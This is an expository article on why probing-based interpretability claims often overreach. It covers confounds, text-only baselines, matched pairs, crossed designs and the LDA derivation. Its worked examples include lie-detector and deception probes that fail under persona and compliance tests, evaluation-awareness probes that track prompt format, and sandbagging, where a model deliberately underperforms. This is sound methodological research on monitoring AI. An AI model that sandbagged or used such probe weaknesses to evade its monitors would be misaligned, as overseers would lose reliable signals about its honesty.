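# Limits of interpretability claims based on probing: class averages, confounds, small samples and single layers

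## How a probing study works and what it can claim

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs and records some of its internal numbers. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers, without changing the network. The first probing studies, around 2015, looked for grammatical and semantic properties of words. More recent ones look for truthfulness, refusal and deception in large language models.

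If the probe predicts the labels well, something in the network's internal state correlates with them. Researchers dispute what else this shows. Belinkov's short 2021 review, *Probing Classifiers*, is the standard early statement of the difficulties. Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a high score, and the choice of classifier affects the result. A correlation with the label does not show that the network uses the correlated information. Researchers must also represent a whole task with a finite dataset and decide beforehand which property to look for. Belinkov also noted that researchers took good scores as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a network's representations, often without defining these terms.

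### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. This running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a plain sum, which at layer 20 comes to

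h₂₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₀ + m₂₀),

where h₀ is the embedding, aₖ is what the attention part of layer k adds, and mₖ is what its MLP adds. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation.) The vector h₂₀ is an example of an activation: the numbers a network holds at one layer and one token position while processing an input.

A prompt of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 1,600 such vectors, and a typical probe uses one of them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the last token as an example of a position that researchers choose in advance. They choose it because, in models that write text from left to right, attention passes information only forwards, so only the last position can receive information from every part of the prompt.

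### From labelled inputs to a score

The researcher first assigns each input to a class, such as "true statement" or "false statement". She then runs the inputs through the network and saves the activation at the chosen layer and position. This produces a table with one row per input and one column per activation dimension, often several thousand columns.

Next she fits the probe to part of the table. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives an activation h the probability

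p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

of belonging to the positive class. The dot product w·h multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b under which the training labels are most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The nearest-centroid rule is simpler still. A centroid is the average activation of all examples in one class. The researcher computes μ₁ for the positive class and μ₀ for the negative class, and assigns each new activation to the class whose centroid is closer. This too is a linear rule, as a line of algebra shows:

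|h − μ₀|² − |h − μ₁|² = 2 Δμ·(h − m).

Here Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean-difference direction and m is the midpoint between the centroids. The rule picks the positive class whenever h lies beyond m in the direction Δμ. Researchers also use Δμ for steering, adding a multiple of it to the activations to shift what the model writes.

Many researchers prefer probes this simple because a more flexible classifier might compute the label from other information in the activation, and a high score would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model.

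The last step is to score the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. The score on the training inputs is nearly worthless, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can separate a hundred training activations perfectly under almost any assignment of labels, even a random one. The held-out inputs must also differ in substance from the training inputs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tested whether language models encode which of two events causes the other, paired each question with its reversed counterpart and kept both on the same side of every split, so that no probe was tested on a near-copy of a training question.

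Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the probe classifies correctly. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. With 12 positive and 12 negative held-out inputs, there are 144 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the probe ranks correctly. A probe can have an AUROC of 1 but an accuracy of only 50% if it scores every positive input above every negative one but its threshold is so low that it classifies all 24 inputs as positive.

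### An invented study

An invented study will serve as a running example of what such a score can support. Researchers write 12 templates and fill in each one ten times to get 120 prompts. Of these, 60 are deceptive, meaning they call for a misleading reply, and 60 are honest. The researchers run the prompts through a language model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations and record the layer-20 residual stream at the final token. They compute the two centroids from 96 prompts and apply the nearest-centroid rule to the other 24, of which it classifies 22 (92%) correctly. Their headline is "the model represents deception as a direction". They don't report how the templates divide between the two classes or why they chose layer 20.

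### Five claims behind one headline

A reader could take that headline to mean any of the following:

1. The label is decodable here: a nearest-centroid rule can predict it from the final-token activation at layer 20, on prompts like these.
2. The concept of deception is decodable, and not merely something that accompanies it in these prompts.
3. The concept lies along one direction.
4. The network computed the concept instead of inheriting it from the input.
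5. The network uses the concept in producing its output.

The claims get stronger in that each usually requires evidence that the ones above it do not. However, a claim can be true even when one above it is false. For example, a network can use a concept that it merely copied from the input, or one that takes more than one direction to describe.

A probe score measures only decodability, and only for a probe of a stated type on a stated distribution of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as an example. They argue that if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. By the same reasoning, the invented study's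 22 correct answers out of 24 support the claim that its label is decodable, but not the other four claims.

Claiming that the concept itself is decodable requires ruling out confounds, which are properties other than the target concept that differ between the classes and could explain the probe's score. For example, the deceptive prompts might be longer or mention a secret more often, and a probe that tracked length or secrecy could then get the same 22 right. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier probes that were highly accurate but turned out to exploit the format of the task.

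The claim that a concept is a direction is geometric, and a successful linear probe does not fully establish it. Any such probe has found some direction that separates the labels, but "deception is a direction" also implies that the same direction serves for the various forms of deception, and that one direction is enough to describe how the activations vary with the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once its author has specified the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

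A low probe score does not prove that a feature is absent, because the definition of the feature alone can decide the result. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The player to move alternates, so a direction that separates "mine" from "yours" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next.

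A probe can detect information that the layers passed along from the input rather than computed. The embedding h₀ remains a term in the residual stream sum at every layer, and attention can carry information about a word from its own position to the last one. If the deceptive prompts contain the word "mislead", traces of that word can reach layer 20 without the network recognising deception. To test whether the network computed the concept, a researcher needs a null model, meaning a version of the data or network without the claimed structure, such as the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practice, reports that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

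A network uses a concept if changing what its activation encodes about that concept changes the output. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed that networks use the concepts probes detect. This assumption can fail even for good probes. When Tiwari and colleagues broke a truth probe down into smaller components, only 12 of the 100 components that the probe's direction matched most closely were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

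An author can slide between these claims by using the word "represents", which has no settled meaning in the field. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is also causally relevant to it. Lee and colleagues use "feature" for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network's internal representations. Two readers who adopt different definitions could agree on every number in the invented study and still disagree about whether the model has a deception feature. Authors who mean that a concept is decodable are better off writing "decodable" than "represents".

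### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper sorts the failures of interpretability findings into four kinds, and the invented study is vulnerable to all of them.

**Estimation error** is variation that comes from the particular data and analysis choices, including failure to correct for multiple comparisons. One more or one fewer correct answer changes the invented study's accuracy by about four percentage points, and another draw of 24 held-out prompts might have given 19 correct answers, or 24. If the researchers tried all 32 layers and reported only the best score, that score is probably too high, because it is the highest of 32 noisy estimates. The train-test split is also a problem. Each template supplies ten prompts and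 24 is not a multiple of ten, so at least one template must have prompts in both sets.

**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the system poorly. Suppose that, in a plane of activation space, honest prompts sit at (0, 0), prompts calling for a false statement sit at (1, 0), and prompts calling for a misleading omission sit at (0, 1). With equal numbers of each kind of deception, Δμ is (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest-centroid rule classifies every prompt correctly. But each kind of deception has its own direction, and Δμ is neither of them. It accounts for half of the squared distance between each deceptive group and the honest one. High accuracy does not reveal this poor fit, because accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each activation falls. To support the claim that deception has a single direction, a researcher has to measure fit in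 a way that would reveal a second one.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. The 96 training activations span at most 96 of the 4,096 dimensions, so adding any vector perpendicular to all of them to a weight vector leaves every training score unchanged. These perpendicular vectors form a space of at least 4,000 dimensions, or at least 3,976 if the scores on the held-out prompts must also stay the same. The nearest-centroid rule returns a single direction because of its formula, not because the data rule out the others.

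Something similar happens in real models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined failures of medical language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions as the invented model. The probes' weight vectors pointed in different directions from vectors obtained by contrasting groups of activations, yet the two classified about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%. In the invented study, more prompts would narrow the choice of directions, but only up to a point. If every deceptive template mentions a secret and no honest one does, adding prompts from the same templates will never distinguish deception from secrecy. When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

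The remaining kind is a **mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim**. The critique's example is a paper that treats linear decodability of a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Similarly, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements using activations from the early to middle layers, then says that the model is determining the truth of a statement at that stage. The probe result is compatible with that claim but does not establish it.

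The first mismatch in the invented study is that the labels record what each prompt calls for, while the headline is about the model. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual questions incorrectly, and it still gave the right answer 40% of the time. Labels for the instruction and for the behaviour would have disagreed on those items. An accurate headline for the invented study would report only that, at layer 20, a nearest-centroid rule fitted to 96 prompts predicted whether a prompt called for deception in 22 of 24 further prompts from the same set of templates.

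## Finding what else differs between the two classes

For the invented study's score to show that deception itself is decodable, deception would have to be the only difference between the two classes that the activations encode. Sets of prompts almost never meet this condition, and a probe can rely mostly on a confound even if the confound doesn't match the label perfectly.

### How a confound enters the probe

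Suppose that the target concept shifts an activation by a vector a of length 1. A confound, such as the mention of a secret, shifts it by a vector b of length 2, perpendicular to a. Each activation is then

h = c + (y/2)a + (z/2)b + noise,

where c is a constant vector, y is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and z is +1 if the confound is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose also that the confound matches the label in 90% of the examples of each class. The average of z is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the positive class and −0.8 in the negative class. If the noise averages out, the difference between the centroids is

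Δμ = a + 0.8b.

The confound contributes a length of 1.6 to Δμ, and the concept contributes a length of 1. The total length is √(1 + 2.56) ≈ 1.89, so the cosine of Δμ with a is 1/1.89 ≈ 0.53 and its cosine with b is 1.6/1.89 ≈ 0.85. A cosine of 1 would mean the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 would mean they are perpendicular.

Now take test data with the correlation reversed, so that the confound matches the label in only 10% of examples. The centroids there differ by a − 0.8b, and the separation of the classes along the probe's direction is

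(a + 0.8b)·(a − 0.8b) = 1 − 0.64 × 4 = 1 − 2.56 = −1.56.

The negative sign means that positive examples now score lower on average than negative ones. With noise small enough to ignore, the nearest-centroid rule gives these results:

| Test data | Confound matches label | Class separation along Δμ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 90% | 3.56 | 90% | 0.99 |
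| No correlation | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Reversed correlation | 10% | −1.56 | 10% | 0.19 |

In every row, the accuracy equals the rate at which the confound matches the label. The confound moves an example's score up or down by 1.6, while the concept moves it by only 0.5, so the confound alone decides the classification. Such a probe would reach about the 92% accuracy of the invented study.

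The sign flips whenever the confound's contribution to Δμ is longer than the concept's. For a confound of length 2, this happens when the confound matches the label in more than 75% of examples. Logistic regression may do better than the centroids because it can learn from the 10% of examples where concept and confound disagree.

### The usual confounds

Most of the confounds that researchers have found in probing datasets belong to a short list.

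- Topic. Deceptive prompts might be about money and honest ones about science.
- Length. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), questions from benchmarks had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the opening messages of ordinary chats.
- Format. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, while ordinary users write free text.
- System prompt, meaning the instructions that come before the conversation. If a researcher obtains lies by telling the model to lie, a probe can read the instruction instead of the lie.
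- Response likelihood. Models trained to be honest usually assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one.
- Instruction compliance. If the user asks the model to state a fact, a false statement also disobeys the user.
- The model's competence on the item. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, discusses probes meant to detect benchmark questions that a model saw during training. If the researcher records the activation after the correct answer, it partly reflects how well the model predicted that answer. A probe could then separate two sets of questions merely because one is easier. Braun therefore requires activations from the end of the question, before any answer.

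Response likelihood and competence are properties of a text and a model together, so a researcher can't find them by reading the prompts.

### A stress test of lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined how much such confounds matter for probes that are supposed to detect lies. They asked whether the probes still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if the character would believe it. Their reason is that a false claim can harm a user whatever role the model was playing.

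The study used 15 characters, each set up by a system prompt. Five are real-world types, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*, and five come from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The final dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a character's beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question twice, once as the assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. A language model checked that the assistant's answers were true and the characters' answers false, and the first author then reviewed them by hand.

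In this form the dataset has a confound, because the system prompt alone is enough to tell whether an answer is true. Likelihood is a second confound, since the true answer was the more likely of the two in 83.1% of pairs, on average across the characters. The researchers therefore built a second version, the shared-persona prefill, in which they inserted both answers as replies under the character's system prompt. The system prompt then no longer distinguishes true answers from false ones. The correlations of truth with likelihood and with role also reverse, since under that prompt the true answer is usually the less likely one and goes against the role.

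Three smaller datasets each set truth against one suspected confound:

- Likelihood (200 responses). The model sees a quiz in which false answers have earned points, so another false answer becomes the more likely continuation. The researchers confirmed this for every pair.
- Persona belief (200 responses). The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves the reply free to agree or disagree.
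- Instruction compliance (400 responses). The system prompt demands, for example, a number in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes and also adapted one of them to chat conversations. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the probes' AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

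| Probe | Training contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True or false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
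| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Honest or deceptive replies in role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney DYL | Reply to "Did you lie?" after a true or false answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
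| MacDiarmid CP | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Marks/Bürger Lie data plus forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, six of the nine earlier versions score between 0.86 and 0.94, which looks like fairly reliable lie detection. With both answers under the character's system prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328. The drop might have come simply from giving the model answers it would not have produced in that context. To check, the researchers placed both answers under the assistant's system prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, and seven of the nine earlier versions did better than under the character's prompt.

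On Llama, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three confounder tests. Scores were worst on the compliance test, where eight of the nine versions fell below chance and one scored as low as 0.032. A score that far below chance means the probe ranks the answers consistently, but by something negatively correlated with truth on this dataset.

The confounder tests don't explain all the failures. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona, and von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounds remain to be found. Conversely, the DolusChat probe on Llama had the worst compliance score in the table but still reached 0.901 under the shared persona, where the true answer also goes against the system prompt. The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character differently, even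 though both count as compliance.

The researchers' own probe uses simple statements about the locations of cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They added questions with a system prompt requiring the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. They inserted both answers and labelled each by whether it was true, so the true answer was always unlikely and went against the prompt. Even without the chemical symbols, adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975.

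The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weak evidence for this probe because its training data targeted those same confounds. The persona results are more informative and less uniform. On Gemma 3, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared persona, below DolusChat's 0.934, and it reached only 0.693 for a British wizard character. The study covers single-turn conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

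The paper also doesn't control for writing style. Under the shared persona, the true answers are still in the assistant's voice and the false ones in the character's. In the example about the Moon landing, the true answer cites "expert consensus" and the false one begins with "It's obvious". A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would have shown how well this difference separates true answers from false ones, but the paper doesn't report one.

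### When the test set gives the answer away

In the lie-detector study, the earlier probes had mostly learned their confounds from their training data. A confound in the test data can also inflate a score, even if the training data have no confound. The best-documented case comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used test set called WikiMIA. Its members, the texts presumed to be in the training data, come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that the two classes can be told apart without using the model. They wrote a rule that extracts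 every date from a text and predicts "member" if the latest one is before 2023. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, the rule found 52.3% of the members, while the best published method with access to a model had found 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words occur in the text found 94.7%. On all eight datasets they examined, some method that didn't use the model beat the best reported result.

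This affects how to interpret a probe's score on WikiMIA. In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a language model on a random half of a set of texts that the model had not seen. They then used the copy's activations to train a probe to distinguish the two halves, and applied the probe to the original model. Because the split was random, publication date could not have been a systematic clue in the probe's training data. On WikiMIA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 with Pythia-2.8B, the highest of the methods compared.

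That score could still reflect dates. A direction that responds to familiar material may respond to people and events widely discussed before the model's training, whether or not the model saw the particular page. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer and learning rate by performance on part of the same benchmark, which would favour settings that pick up dates. Braun argues that a score on such a split combines memorisation with the difference between the two sets of texts. We can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

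Liu and colleagues' probe did much worse in a test without the date problem, on a model whose makers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training data. Members and non-members came from the same benchmarks, and the probe's AUROC was 0.540 on one and 0.519 on the other. These figures don't prove that the WikiMIA result came entirely from dates, because the model was different and had seen each question only once or twice, which makes detection very hard. But they are the better guide to how well the probe works when dates don't distinguish members from non-members.

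### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

The first remedy is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and the same split into training and test data as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It converts each prompt into word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and trains a logistic regression to predict the label from them. The study repeats this with pairs of adjacent words and with sequences of three to five characters, and it also tries prompt length alone. The probe has to outperform the best of these four classifiers.

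The higher a baseline scores, the less a probe can improve on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but a TF-IDF baseline, which uses only word frequencies, reached 73%. Even a perfect probe could have improved on that by only 27 percentage points. Words could therefore account for most of the probes' accuracy, though the paper is right that they don't account for all of it.

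The comparison is more informative on texts whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes for the capabilities a query calls for. The probes were right 79.09% of the time on the aspect each query was built to test. A classifier based on word sequences and another based on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) were each right about 62% of the time.

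The comparison also depends on the test data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than its probe when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. Word-count classifiers can do much worse when the vocabulary changes, so the gap partly measures how well each method handles new wording. To learn whether the probe's score on the training distribution required activations, a researcher should also compare the two methods on held-out data from that distribution.

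If the text-only classifier matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond the surface features the classifier used. If the probe does better, the activations contain something those features miss, but it may still be a confound. For example, word counts can't capture whether a reply follows its instructions when the required format changes from prompt to prompt, or how likely a particular model was to write that reply.

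### Building matched pairs

A researcher can try to remove a confound, rather than measure it, by making the two classes alike in every other respect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, did this for arithmetic errors. They generated 500 multi-step problems and made altered copies in which an earlier step had a wrong result. Each copy has the same question and solution structure as its original, so a probe can't succeed by recognising hard problems. On all five model variants they tested, a probe separated correct from corrupted contexts with an AUROC above 0.98.

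The pairs still differ in the altered value itself, so its digits, units, magnitude and length can correlate with the label, as Goel and colleagues note. To check whether their probe relied on the marks of one type of error, they trained it on four types, such as results that were off by one or ten times too large, and tested it on a fifth. They report that the probe still detected errors. This rules out a separate signature for each type as the explanation, but not a surface feature that several types share.

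Matching also doesn't establish what the probe has detected. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the corrupted step would lead the model to a wrong final answer. It therefore detects that the context contains an error, not that the model is about to fail, although the first result could have been described just as naturally either way.

Matching is even harder when the texts already exist. Das and colleagues examined a set of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The set's creators had limited both classes to works published between 1850 and 1910, but the library had changed the format of its prefaces over the years, for instance by switching links from ".htm" to ".html". A classifier using such details found 55.1% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it still found 16.6% without any formatting. Das and colleagues prefer to split the texts randomly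 before training. Braun proposes that, when this is impossible, the two sets should be similar enough that someone who sees only the text does no better than chance at telling which set an item came from.

### Crossing the concept with the confound

A researcher who has identified a confound can vary it independently of the concept. If the concept and the confound each have two values, there are four combinations. If both values of the confound occur equally often in each class, the average of z is zero in both classes, so the term 0.8b disappears and Δμ equals a.

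Devbunova applied this design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Earlier probes had learned to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational lines taken from a benchmark. She also matched the lengths of the two original sets. The figures are the percentages of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

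| Probe training | Benchmark questions | Conversational lines from a benchmark | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed data | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

In the first row, the probe's output tracks prompt format almost perfectly. Rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone had practically no effect, so the output depended on the prompt's structure rather than its tone.

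The second row is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as the probe recovering a genuine signal about context. But all the evaluation prompts came from four benchmarks and all the deployment prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, so a probe could get the second row right by recognising the source. This explanation is plausible because the probe classified every conversational line as evaluation, even though these lines are opening turns of dialogues and contain little that would mark them as a test. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so they could not reveal the problem. A better test would draw all four combinations from one source, or hold out whole sources.

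Rewriting requests can introduce new confounds. The language model that wrote the benchmark-style requests sometimes also filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as evaluation. That result would have made the probe look much less dependent on format.

### Reversed correlations and new domains

A test set with the correlation reversed is the most direct check for a suspected confound, because it can push the AUROC below 0.5. Uncorrelated data usually only lower the score, which can happen for many reasons. A probe can still score above 0.5 on reversed data while depending substantially on the confound, because in the calculation with a and b, the sign flips only if the confound contributes more to Δμ than the concept does. The drop in score from the original to the reversed data is therefore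 worth reporting, along with whether the score stays above chance.

Reversal also works only for confounds the researcher has thought of. Testing the probe in new domains can expose others, since they may change along with the subject matter. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and applied it to three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two sets about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't fully carry over.

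Such a failure has more than one possible explanation. The probe may have learned a confound, or the model may represent role-played deception and sandbagging differently. Success can mislead too if the new data contain the same confound. For example, several of the lie detectors did well on entirely new characters as long as the system prompt still revealed the answer.

### Restricting the probe to part of the activation space

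If a probe picks up confounds because it can use thousands of dimensions, limiting it to a few well-chosen ones might help. Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of their training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. They then used some of the labels from each new dataset to search for the components that worked best on it. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new data. Suitable directions therefore exist, but finding them this way requires labels from the new domain.

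For that situation, the researchers asked a language model to describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and to rate how well it would generalise. Restricting a probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of dimensions, which fits the suspicion that the original probe relied on features of its training data. The experiments cover one model and one training dataset. They did not test whether removing a chosen component changes what the model does, so the descriptions are still guesses about what the components encode.

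Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions a probe could use before looking at its training data. They had a model answer questions in 8 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and 7 honest ones, such as a fact checker, along with a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each role and computed the principal components of these averages. The probe could use only each activation's positions along the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

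Across ten datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most combinations of training and test data. They sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the restriction removes shortcuts that work only within that dataset. The evidence comes from two small Llama models, and some test sets have as few as 22 examples.

A restricted probe can avoid only the confounds outside its chosen dimensions. Spin doctors and fact checkers also differ in tone and vocabulary, and the persona coordinates may include those differences. The flat-earther in the lie-detector study sincerely says false things, so a direction from honest to deceptive roles may not separate his false statements from true ones. Restricted probes therefore need the same crossed and reversed tests as other probes.

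### What the paper must declare

A reader can judge these risks only if the paper explains how each example got its label, because different labelling methods introduce different confounds. If labels are based on the instruction given to the model, the classes also differ in the wording of that instruction. If they are based on the source of a text, the classes also differ in every other way the sources do, as in the evaluation-awareness data. If they are based on the model's behaviour, someone or something has to judge that behaviour, and the judge's rules affect which examples go in each class. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label the responses and dropped the ambiguous ones, so their scores apply to clear cases. Random assignment, as in Liu and colleagues' training data, removes systematic differences between the texts, but it works only for properties a researcher can impose, such as membership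 in a training set.

The paper should also say which correlates the researchers varied independently of the label, which they matched between the classes and which they did not control. For the invented study, a sufficient statement might be: "The labels record what each template asks for, regardless of the model's reply. Half the templates in each class mention a secret. Prompt lengths have the same distribution in both classes. We did not control topic, and four deceptive templates contain the word 'mislead'." Secrecy and length would then be poor explanations for the 22 correct answers, but topic and the word "mislead" would remain possible ones. The obvious next test is to use prompts with the topics swapped between the classes and the word removed.

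## Checking whether class averages are an adequate summary

A study can control every confound and still misdescribe its data by relying on class averages. The invented study reduced 96 training activations to two centroids, and its headline claim that the model represents deception as a direction is based on the line between them. But two classes can differ even when their averages are equal. When the averages do differ, the line between them may still separate the classes poorly.

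### From distances to weights

The nearest-centroid rule picks the positive class whenever 2Δμ·(h − m) is positive. It is therefore a linear classifier with weights Δμ, and its boundary passes through the midpoint m at right angles to Δμ. The spread of the activations around their centroids doesn't appear in the formula, so tightly packed and widely scattered classes with the same centroids produce the same boundary.

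Taking the spread into account requires the within-class covariance Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates around the class centroid, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same Σ. The density of class k at the point h is then proportional to

exp(−½ (h − μₖ)·Σ⁻¹(h − μₖ)).

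The inverse Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where activations vary widely. If a share π₁ of all examples is positive and a share π₀ is negative, Bayes' rule gives the log odds that h belongs to the positive class:

½[(h − μ₀)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − (h − μ₁)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ₁)] + log(π₁/π₀).

The bracket is the difference between the two squared distances with Σ⁻¹ inserted. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, leaving

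log odds = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·(h − m) + log(π₁/π₀).

On data of this kind, choosing the positive class whenever the log odds exceed zero minimizes the average error rate. This method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ instead of Δμ.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the adjustment as stretching and squeezing the activation space until the within-class spread is the same in every direction, then comparing distances to the centroids in the new coordinates. They also prove that, with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ and whose means differ by Δμ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. A logistic-regression probe and a centroid probe can therefore find different directions even with unlimited data.

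The two weight vectors point the same way if ΣΔμ is a multiple of Δμ. This requires that, within each class, an activation's position along Δμ be uncorrelated with its position in every perpendicular direction. The simplest case is equal spread in all directions.

The derivation therefore justifies the nearest-centroid rule under four assumptions:

1. Each class forms a single, roughly Gaussian cluster.
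2. Both classes have the same covariance. Otherwise the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the best boundary is curved.
3. The spread doesn't tilt the best direction away from Δμ.
4. The threshold suits the class proportions. The midpoint is right only if the classes are equally common.

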